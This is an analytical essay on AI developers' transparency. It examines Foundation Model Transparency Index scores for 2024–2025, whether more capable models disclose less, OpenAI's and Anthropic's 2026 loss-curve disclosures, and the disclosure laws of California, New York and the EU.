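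The table gives every score from the 2025 edition, and the 2024 score where there is one. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) names the models. The 2024 scores come from Wan and colleagues and from the previous edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Some are taken directly from these sources, and the others are calculated by adding up the changes they report.

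| Company | Model (2025) | 2024 score | 2025 score | Change | Wrote its own 2025 report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | +31 | Yes |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | +16 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
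| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | | 32 | | No |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | | 26 | | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | | 14 | | No |
| xAI | Grok 3 | | 14 | | No |

The thirteen scores add up to 529, for an average of 40.69. The researchers' paper and announcement round this down to 40. The results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41 and gives the fall as 17 points. The 2024 average was 57.93, so the unrounded fall is 17.2 points, slightly less than the 18-point difference between 58 and 40. The 2025 average is still above the first edition's average of 37, in 2023.

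IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM disclosed, for example, that its model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. It was also the only company to let outsiders such as auditors see its training data. Wan and colleagues concluded from the range of scores, 14 to 95, that how much a company discloses depends mainly on how much it cares about transparency, since nothing in the industry forces companies to be open or prevents it.

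### Anthropic's 46

Anthropic came fourth, and its points were very unevenly spread. The figures below come from its results on each group of indicators.

| Domain | Points available | Anthropic | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | 3 | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | 17 | 13.8 |
| Downstream | 36 | 26 | 17.8 |

Anthropic earned every point for its acceptable use rules, its model behavior policy, and its protections for businesses and developers who build on Claude. It earned four of five points on safeguards in the model itself. Wan and colleagues also call it a leader in publishing usage data because it released findings from a million consumer conversations.

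Anthropic received its three upstream points for minor disclosures. It listed its general methods of acquiring data, named its web crawler and explained how websites can block it, and described how it tells users that it may train on their chats. It received no points for disclosing the amount or make-up of its data, its computing power, its energy use or its costs. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it said the information was proprietary.

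Anthropic missed the compute-provider point, which nine companies earned by naming the owner of the computers they trained on. It had announced partnerships with Google and Amazon but did not say which of them had supplied the computing for Claude 4.

Anthropic's total of 46 combines 65% of the points on the model and its use with 9% of those on what went into it. People worried about misuse would find Anthropic fairly open, but an author trying to learn whether Claude was trained on her books would find almost nothing.

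### Different companies in the average

Bommasani and colleagues scored 14 developers in May 2024, but five of them were not scored the next year: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI, and the group behind the StarCoder model (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow). Those five had averaged about 63, and StarCoder's developers had the top score of 85. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

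The effect of these changes is easy to calculate by moving from one average to the other in steps.

| Companies in the average | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Only the nine that returned, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

The nine returning companies' combined score fell from 498 points in 2024 to 443 in 2025, an average loss of 6.1 points each. The other 11.1 points of the fall in the average score, about 65% of it, came from losing five high-scoring companies and adding four low-scoring ones.

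The researchers also selected companies differently in the two editions. In 2024 they scored only companies that agreed to take part and fill in a long questionnaire about themselves. The average of 58 therefore excludes xAI, which was invited but didn't submit a report. The 2025 average of 40 includes several companies that were unwilling to fill in the questionnaire. One was xAI, which the researchers scored without its cooperation, and its score of 14 pulled the average down.

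The wider selection makes the 2025 average a better guide to the industry, since a picture of AI in 2025 should include DeepSeek and xAI, but it also makes the comparison with 2024 misleading. Some changes in membership also reflect companies' own choices. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025, and Stability AI stopped replying. A company that stops answering has arguably become less transparent, but it drops out of the average instead of lowering it.

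The 6-point fall is an average of only nine companies, so a single company can change it a lot. Without Mistral, the average fall is just over 2 points, and without IBM it is nearly 11. The median company lost 6 points, close to the average, and seven of the nine lost ground. Most of the companies declined slightly, Meta and Mistral fell very sharply, and IBM and Writer made big gains, a pattern that no single number shows accurately.

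### Different questions

Even the 6-point fall comes from comparing scores on two different sets of indicators. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index deliberately made many of its indicators harder to satisfy. In 2024, a company could earn a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", and an answer as vague as "text generation" could count. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The average score on capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, even though 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Some of that fall came from adding new companies, but much of it probably reflects the stricter standard.

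Other changes helped companies. The researchers now ask for only the five largest data sources of each kind, instead of all of them. A company that rents its computers can also earn the point for energy use by explaining what information it lacks and who has it.

On balance, the new questions probably lowered scores, but nobody can tell by how much from the published results. To find out, the researchers would have to score the 2024 models on the 2025 questions, or the 2025 models on the old ones.

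Scores for computing power are the closest to comparable between 2024 and 2025, because Wan and colleagues kept most of those indicators largely the same. The average fell from 51% to 26%. Newcomers don't explain the whole drop, since the nine returning companies averaged only about 30% in 2025. But the 2024 average includes companies that later left, such as StarCoder's developers, who had earned every upstream point. The evidence suggests that companies disclosed less about computing power in 2025, but how much less is uncertain.

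### Fewer companies wrote their own reports

All 14 developers wrote their own reports in 2024, and seven companies did in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30%. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Among returning companies, only Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

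A company that writes a report can reveal information it has never published before. Bommasani and colleagues found that in 2024 developers did this on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without the new information, the average would have been about 44 instead of 58. Much of the rise from 37 in 2023 therefore came from asking companies directly, and some of the later fall came from companies no longer answering.

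The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six that did not.

| Returning companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that wrote reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
| Anthropic and Mistral | 53.0 | 32.0 | −21.0 |
| All nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The average score of the seven companies that reported the same way both times hardly fell, but only because IBM and Writer gained. The other five (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) fell by an average of 12 points, and a change in reporting method can't explain their decline.

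It probably doesn't explain much of Anthropic's 5-point fall either. Anthropic responded at length after seeing its initial scores, so the researchers did not rely only on what they could find. They also used an AI agent, built on Claude 4, to search for documents they had missed. For Anthropic, the agent found additional relevant information on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on 9. People decided all the scores. Anthropic repeatedly answered that it would not share the information, and filling in its own form would not have changed that.

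Wan and colleagues suspected that companies unwilling to write reports are more secretive in general, so they looked at six indicators that require a company to have released something publicly, such as its code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, compared with 3.5 for the others. This gap is much narrower than the gap in total scores. The companies that didn't write reports do seem more secretive, but a large part of their disadvantage comes from not writing one.

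### What companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues knew that new questions, new companies and a new reporting method could all affect the average. To argue that transparency really declined, they also point to specific information that companies gave in 2024 and withheld in 2025, some of it on indicators that had not changed.

| Company | In the 2024 edition | In the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
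| AI21 Labs | Trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens | Gave no figure |
| OpenAI | Named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider | Named no provider |
| Amazon | Explained how it labels new versions and warns customers about them | Did not publish its versioning rules |
| Meta | Trained on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Gave the type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Let anyone download the model | Kept the model closed |

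These examples are not equally serious. Meta's new answer is still useful, because the 7.38 million chip-hours it reported are a better basis for estimating training compute than the number of chips alone. Mistral's loss reflects its switch from a small open flagship model, Mistral 7B, to a closed commercial one. Mistral may have been as open about its small models as before, but the public learned less about its most important product, and its upstream score fell from 15 to 0.

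OpenAI's case is clearer, because it wrote its own report in both years and still fell 14 points. Its GPT-4 documentation described how human reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and how OpenAI warned, suspended or banned users who broke the rules. The corresponding passage for o3 says only that the model can refuse to use an image tool if a request may break OpenAI's policies.

The evidence is strongest for Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, with declines in all three domains. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that described the kinds of content the model should refuse to produce, but it published no technical report for Llama 4. Google published documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained it had broken its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI.

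The longer record also supports the researchers. Six companies have appeared in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All six scored higher in 2024 than in 2023, then lower in 2025. Their average rose from 36 to 54, then fell to 43, losing about 60% of the gain. This reversal too combines real changes in disclosure with changes in the index.

Companies defend some of the secrecy. Google argued that publishing its training compute along with details of its data and architecture would help competitors copy its approach and help attackers find weaknesses. The argument is reasonable for some technical details, but a description of how OpenAI warns or bans abusive users seems unlikely to reveal how to build a rival model.

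The evidence therefore supports a decline at several major companies, most clearly Meta and OpenAI, but not the claim that the typical company became 18 points less transparent in a year. When the researchers announced the results, they introduced the fall from 58 to 40 with the phrase "With this change in criteria in mind", a caveat that readers miss if they see only the two numbers.

### Criticisms of the index

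The most detailed criticism of the index concerns its first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, whereas researchers usually call a model transparent if they can inspect the model, its training data and its tests. By EleutherAI's count, access to the model and its data was worth only 3 of the 100 points. GPT-4 scored 48 although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model.

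EleutherAI's writers had an interest in the matter, because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that they thought the index had scored unfairly. But the objection still applies to the 2025 edition, which gives four points for releasing the model's weights, the training code and the data, with enough detail for others to rebuild the dataset. A company can easily make up those points with policies and user documentation.

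EleutherAI also warned that a public score leads companies to hire people to write documents that satisfy the checklist but reveal little. IBM's results partly support this concern. In 2025 the researchers supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples. However, IBM's score of 95 also reflects real disclosure, since it released costs, energy figures and data sources that most competitors kept secret.

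Giving every indicator one point creates another problem, because some indicators depend on others. In the researchers' sample answers, a company that used 5 × 10^25 calculations in training divides that number by a standard efficiency figure to get about 13,000 megawatt-hours of energy. It then multiplies the energy by one factor to estimate carbon emissions (about 5,000 tonnes) and by another to estimate water use. A company can therefore gain or lose four points depending on whether it publishes one number. Anthropic raised a similar complaint about architecture, which two indicators cover.

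The scoring rules sometimes give a company more credit for admitting it doesn't know something than for disclosing part of it. On the treatment of people who create training data, Anthropic described the wellbeing standards it expects from suppliers but did not give the workers' pay or countries, and it scored zero. A company that said it didn't know about their working conditions would have earned the point.

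A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how thorough a disclosure is. IBM answered the indicator on risk evaluation with its model's scores for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and leaks of personal data. Anthropic earned the same point, although it publishes much longer accounts of its risk testing. If a company doubled the length and detail of its system cards, its score might not change.

EleutherAI wanted the researchers to publish error bars, since people often disagree about whether an answer is good enough. The 138 disagreements in 2025 averaged nearly 11 per company. Discussion presumably settled most of them correctly, but a change of 2 points at Amazon or 5 at Anthropic is small compared with the number of disagreements. The drops at Meta and Mistral are much too large for such disagreements to explain.

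Some of the criticism preceded changes and may have prompted them. EleutherAI had complained that companies renting their computers often can't find out how much energy they use, and the 2025 rules allow for that. It had also asked how much scores moved during negotiations with companies, and Wan and colleagues now report the average change. They also disclose possible conflicts of interest. The Stanford centre and institute behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, and Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished the scores. The researchers say none of this affected the results. The team publishes each company's answers with a reason for every point given or refused, so outsiders can check the scoring.

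The index's website lists the December 2025 edition as its latest, so it has no newer figures than VandeHei and Allen's. Wan, Klyman and colleagues have since published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2026). They expect the next edition to show more openness about training data, because European law now requires companies to publish a summary of it. If they keep the 2025 questions and most of the same companies, that edition will be the first since 2024 whose scores can be compared directly with the previous year's.

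## Whether stronger models and richer companies disclose less

VandeHei and Allen also quote the claim that "the most capable models are now the least transparent." This is roughly true of information about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, but not of information about risks. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks than most other companies did in 2025. There is little evidence that companies disclose less because they earn more.

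### Where the sentence comes from

The words come from the first highlight of the first chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. They are the second half of a sentence about companies producing over 90% of 2025's notable AI models. As support, the report notes that developers no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration "for several of the most resource-intensive systems", including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a measure of its size.

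This evidence is about expensive models. Stanford HAI did not compare disclosure across models of different ability. More expensive models are usually more capable, but not always. The same chapter mentions OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute publishes its models' training data and code.

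The figures on training code only weakly support the claim that stronger models disclose less. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had open-source code. Since 84% of the models lacked training code, its absence doesn't distinguish the most capable ones. Epoch AI also selected the models by hand, so the list doesn't cover every model released that year.

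Parameter counts are better evidence. The largest published counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, partly because the leading companies stopped publishing them. Outside estimates of the computing power used in training have kept rising, so anyone who relied on published sizes would wrongly conclude that the biggest models had stopped growing.

Stanford HAI's chapter on responsible AI also uses the Openness Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index scores how freely people can download and use a model and how much its developer reveals about methods and data. The 14 models in the chapter's chart score from 2 to 16. The text describes these scores as low on a scale that runs to 100, but the chart's axis stops at 18. If 18 is the maximum, the top two models, Olmo 3 32B Think and K2 Think, earned nearly full marks. They are also the only two with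 any points for pretraining data.

The Openness Index doesn't show whether the claim is true either, because the strongest models are missing from the chart. Anyone can download 13 of the 14 models listed. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, has the lowest score, but it is one of Anthropic's smaller models. The only OpenAI models on the chart are two that the company gives away.

Two weeks before the column, Lynch (2026) wrote more carefully in Stanford's own summary, *Inside the AI Index*, that the most capable models were "among the least transparent". The evidence fits that wording better.

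### Ingredients, capabilities, risks and use

Wan and colleagues published transparency index results that allow a more direct test. The table compares four companies at the technical frontier in spring 2025 with the average of the other nine. Each percentage is the share of available points earned, with the index's narrower categories combined.

| Kind of information | Points available | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Other nine |
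|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing power | 26 | 12% | 19% | 4% | 4% | 33% |
| Basic facts about the model | 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Capabilities | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 47% |
| Risks and safeguards | 10 | 70% | 30% | 70% | 0% | 31% |
| Use and its effects | 12 | 42% | 17% | 17% | 0% | 31% |
| Rules for the model and its users | 9 | 100% | 78% | 67% | 67% | 64% |

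The claim that stronger models and richer companies disclose less holds best for training data and computing power, where the four leading companies scored an average of 10%, less than a third of the others' average. IBM raises the others' average by earning every point, but without IBM it is still 25%. Wan and colleagues also found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

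Even here, "the least" is an overstatement, because Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points and neither had one of the strongest models. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Lynch, yet the company earned 44% of the points for computing power, more than any developer except IBM and Writer.

On capabilities, the four companies each earned one point out of four, for publishing test results. Every other company except Midjourney did the same. The four did not list the abilities they had specifically trained for, or release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to check the results by repeating the tests. A model can score well by memorising the answers, but no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

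Anthropic and OpenAI, however, disclosed more about risks than most of the 13 companies. They were two of only four that tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and only they and IBM published tests of how well their safeguards worked. But Google earned 30% of the points for risks and safeguards, and xAI earned none. Companies with similarly capable models differed so much that capability can't be what determines how much they disclose about risk.

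The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has the same imbalance between risks and training data.

AI companies disclose little about how people use their models, and none published detailed usage figures for its flagship model. Anthropic disclosed more than average because of its studies of what people use Claude for, while Google and OpenAI disclosed less.

These differences don't show in the total score. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI came fourth, fifth and seventh, ahead of DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and their average of 40.7 equals the average for all 13 companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. OpenAI earned only two points that Anthropic missed, one for its programme that rewards people who report flaws and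 one for its policy on keeping and deleting data.

### Do richer companies disclose less?

The index doesn't clearly show that rich companies score lower than poor ones, or that a company's score falls as its revenue grows. Both should be true if money made companies secretive.

Wan and colleagues divided the companies into six established technology firms and seven startups. Using the paper's own grouping, the final scores average 41.0 for the established firms and 40.4 for the startups. The paper instead reports averages of 46.4 and 35.6, which would mean that the richer group disclosed more. The figure of 46.4 is correct only without xAI, which the paper lists among the established firms, so whether there is a gap depends on that one company.

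Growth doesn't predict disclosure well either. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while its annual revenue grew twelvefold. The average fall among the nine returning companies was slightly larger, and Mistral, a much smaller business, lost 37 points. Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's score rose by 10 points as its revenue grew from $41 million to $4.6 billion. OpenAI was also growing fast, but its score fell by 13 points over the same two years.

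The questions changed between editions, so these comparisons are rough. They also don't cover the growth reported in the column, which came after the researchers published the scores.

A company's customer type predicts its score much better than its wealth does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. The gap was widest upstream, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest.

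Wan and colleagues attribute this to differences in what customers need to know. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests. A person using a chatbot rarely has that reason. IBM's marketing addresses this concern by contrasting its models with others trained on pirated data.

Anthropic doesn't fit the explanation neatly. Wan and colleagues put it in the mixed group because it offers both a mobile app and direct access for developers, but most of its revenue comes from businesses. Those customers kept buying Claude even though Anthropic told the public almost nothing about its training data. Amazon, in the business-focused group, scored only 39.

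A company with one of the best models may disclose less because it doesn't need openness to win customers. IBM and Writer, whose models each cost about $10 million or less to build, may need to compete on trust. If so, a strong model both brings in revenue and lets a company keep more secret, and the revenue itself doesn't cause the secrecy. This explanation is plausible, but the index can't confirm it.

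Thirteen companies are too few to separate such explanations. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and a single outlier like IBM can make one appear or disappear. The companies' characteristics also overlap. All four business-focused companies wrote their own transparency reports, which tends to raise scores, but only two of the seven mixed companies did. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the four business-focused ones averaged 68 and the other three averaged 36, so the method of reporting doesn't explain the whole gap, though these groups are very small.

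A comparison from a single year also cannot show whether secrecy affects revenue or revenue affects secrecy. Secrecy could raise revenue by slowing competitors, or high revenue could let a company ignore requests for information. Distinguishing these explanations would take many years of scores for the same companies on the same questions.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Copyright gives AI companies a strong reason to hide their training data, because listing sources gives potential claimants evidence. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. IBM was the only company in the index to name its sources of licensed data, even though journalists had reported many deals between AI developers and publishers. But copyright can't explain why companies withhold their electricity use or the number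 of chips they trained on.

Competition explains more of the secrecy about computing power and design. AI companies spend heavily on computing and may see the details as an advantage over rivals. Amazon declined to disclose information on 33 indicators and Google on 30. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property whenever it called information proprietary, so it is hard to judge whether the reason applies equally well to each question.

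Security is sometimes a good reason to disclose less. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where the company would collect it. But eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft. If companies can safely publish that, security doesn't justify withholding information about every sensitive subject.

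Publishing evidence of a risk can also increase a company's legal liability, because anyone the model later harms could use the document to show that the company knew. Wan and colleagues give this as one reason companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published their risk tests anyway, so for them the benefits presumably outweighed the legal risk. Both companies tell the public they take safety seriously, and published tests help make that believable.

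Companies publish what helps them. Good test results attract customers and investors. Terms of use can protect a company in court, and all 13 companies disclosed theirs. Investors also need to know what a model cost to build to judge whether it can pay for itself, but only IBM and Writer disclosed this.

Companies without the strongest models also withhold information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training had taken 6 × 10^23 calculations and gave estimates of energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it withheld all three figures, although it still had the third-highest transparency score.

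### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned to predict text, information that AI companies usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token. It is called loss, or log-perplexity, and it is the average penalty for the model's predictions over a text of N tokens:

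loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing between four equally likely options.

OpenAI gave the loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI also included a figure for an internal model.

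Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the need for shared safety measures to be more urgent. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka praised it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) as rare openness from a closed lab. Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's comment that this was "More than Anthropic did!"

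Anthropic followed on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which described this as "responding in kind". In this case, competition between the two companies led to more disclosure.

Anthropic had already released figures on its internal work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic had earned no points on that last subject in the 2025 index. In 2026 it also published reports on security incidents that its models had caused.

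### Does selective disclosure answer the complaint?

These disclosures address part of VandeHei and Allen's concern that the power of AI was outpacing public understanding. A loss curve is direct evidence of how fast models are improving, and OpenAI's showed an acceleration that outsiders could previously only infer. None of the index's 100 indicators covers such a curve, so a company could become much more open about the pace of its progress without gaining a point.

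The loss curves show how well a model predicts text, but not which data the company used, where the data came from, how much computing power training took or what it cost. Authors, energy regulators and outside researchers therefore can't use the curves to fill the gap that the index found in upstream disclosure.

They are also hard to check or compare. Only OpenAI has the code on which it tested its models, so nobody else can repeat the measurement or run it on Claude. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki named the difficulty of comparing companies as one of four problems with his proposal. He also noted that loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Much of a model's skill at science and programming comes from that later stage, when developers reward it for good answers.

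Larsen and colleagues add that companies could manipulate the measure if it became a limit. A developer, they say, could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would do badly at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. This is mainly an objection to using loss as a limit, but it also means a company's curve could be accurate and still misleading about what its models can do.

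The larger problem is that each company chooses what to reveal. Both loss curves came with proposals for slowing AI development, and a company is more likely to publish figures that support its argument. Figures that show rapid progress are also good advertising. A month before releasing its curve, Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. A loss curve is also useful to competitors, yet Anthropic published its own. Outsiders can't judge whether it was right to publish the curve and withhold the evidence, because they can't see what it removed.

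Voluntary disclosure can also end without notice. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its computing and energy figures after one year, and OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same with their loss curves if the next results were embarrassing or too useful to a competitor.

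## What the law required AI companies to disclose

The column's fifth premise is that American federal law does not require such disclosures, so it does not stop companies from ending them at will. VandeHei and Allen write that the federal government "requires zero transparency", and later that there are no "meaningful requirements to disclose details of how models are trained".

On April 29, 2026, no act of Congress required AI companies to publish information about their models, so the claim about the federal government was close to the truth. Two California laws and one European Union law did require it. The claim about training was therefore right about federal law, but it holds for California and the European Union only if their rules were too weak to be "meaningful".

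### Who requires disclosure, and who receives it

Unlike a federal law, a state law applies only to business connected with that state, but it can still have national effects. California requires Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, to post information on their websites, where anyone in the world can read it. European law applies to American companies that sell their models in Europe.

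Some disclosure laws make a company publish information, while others let the company send it to an authority that keeps it confidential. Officials can act on a confidential report, but the public learns little from it.

A voluntary agreement can produce as much information as a legal duty, but a company that leaves the agreement breaks no law.

### The law on April 29, 2026

The table is based on the legal texts of *California SB 53* (2025) and *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws; the bill amending New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026); and the European Commission's *Article 53*. The European fines are from WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

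| Law | Who is covered | What they must disclose | To whom | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; a report on each new model | The public | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | The same | Risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | State emergency office, in confidence | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
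| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to the public in California | Summary of training data | The public | January 1, 2026 | None stated |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, for models in New York | Much the same as SB 53, plus a statement of ownership | The public and a new state office | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Summary of training content | The public | August 2, 2025 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
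| EU AI Act | The same | Technical documentation | Regulators on request; a separate set for businesses that build on the model | August 2, 2025 | The same |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Steps that help show compliance with the Act | Mainly regulators | July 2025 | None of its own |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It sets stricter disclosure rules for large frontier developers, those whose revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded a threshold. Anthropic's 2024 revenue would have been too low, but its growth brought it under these rules, with 2025 revenue about nine times the threshold.

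A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Each time the developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a system card.

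These rules probably covered Claude Mythos Preview even though Anthropic did not sell it to the public. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model itself. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could find flaws in their own software. If the model was large enough, California law therefore required Anthropic to publish some of the information in its system card.

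Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for training, so outsiders can't check whether the model was large enough for the law to cover. The state legislature anticipated this problem and required California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify which models the definitions cover.

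### Did any law cover how models are trained?

Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 requires companies to disclose information about their training data. It had been in force for four months when the column appeared. Developers must post a summary of the data before releasing a generative AI system to the public in California. The summary covers twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

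Anthropic told the transparency index in 2025 that the amount of data it used was proprietary. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so a company can no longer withhold the amount on that ground, although it may give it "in general ranges". Conventus Law points out that the law also does not define "high-level summary" or provide a compliance mechanism. A developer could name "publicly available internet data" as its source and argue that it had complied.

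AB 2013 did not apply to Mythos Preview because the public couldn't use it. The law applied to Claude Fable 5 in June, but DeepLearning.AI listed the model's training data among the things Anthropic had not disclosed. If Anthropic had posted a summary, it was evidently too general to change that assessment.

European law covers much more of the missing information, but most of it goes to regulators. Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a company's technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture and size, the sources of its training data, and the computing power and energy used. Anthropic and OpenAI scored worst on these subjects in the transparency index. A company must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and officials must keep it confidential. The public gets only a summary of the training content, which must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow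 an official template.

The EU also covers far more models, with a threshold a thousandth of California's. Its guidelines include language models trained with over 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, as the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out.

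Companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, while those that refuse have to show it some other way. According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign, Meta refused, and products already on the market have until 2027 to comply.

The European duties had applied since August 2025, but in April 2026 the Commission still could not investigate companies or fine them. It would gain those powers in August 2026, as Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

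VandeHei and Allen's word "meaningful" is therefore easier to defend than it first appears. The law that made companies publish facts about training stated no penalty, and regulators could not yet enforce the law that covered the most important facts. But "weak and new" would have been more accurate than "no meaningful requirements". Weak rules can also become stronger without a new law, as the EU's did three months later.

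California's fines are also small for companies of this size. At a run rate of $30 billion, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The EU could fine it up to 3 per cent of its annual revenue, which would be about $138 million on 2025 figures.

New York's law was not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on December 19, 2025, and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and it lets the new state office add its own reporting requirements.

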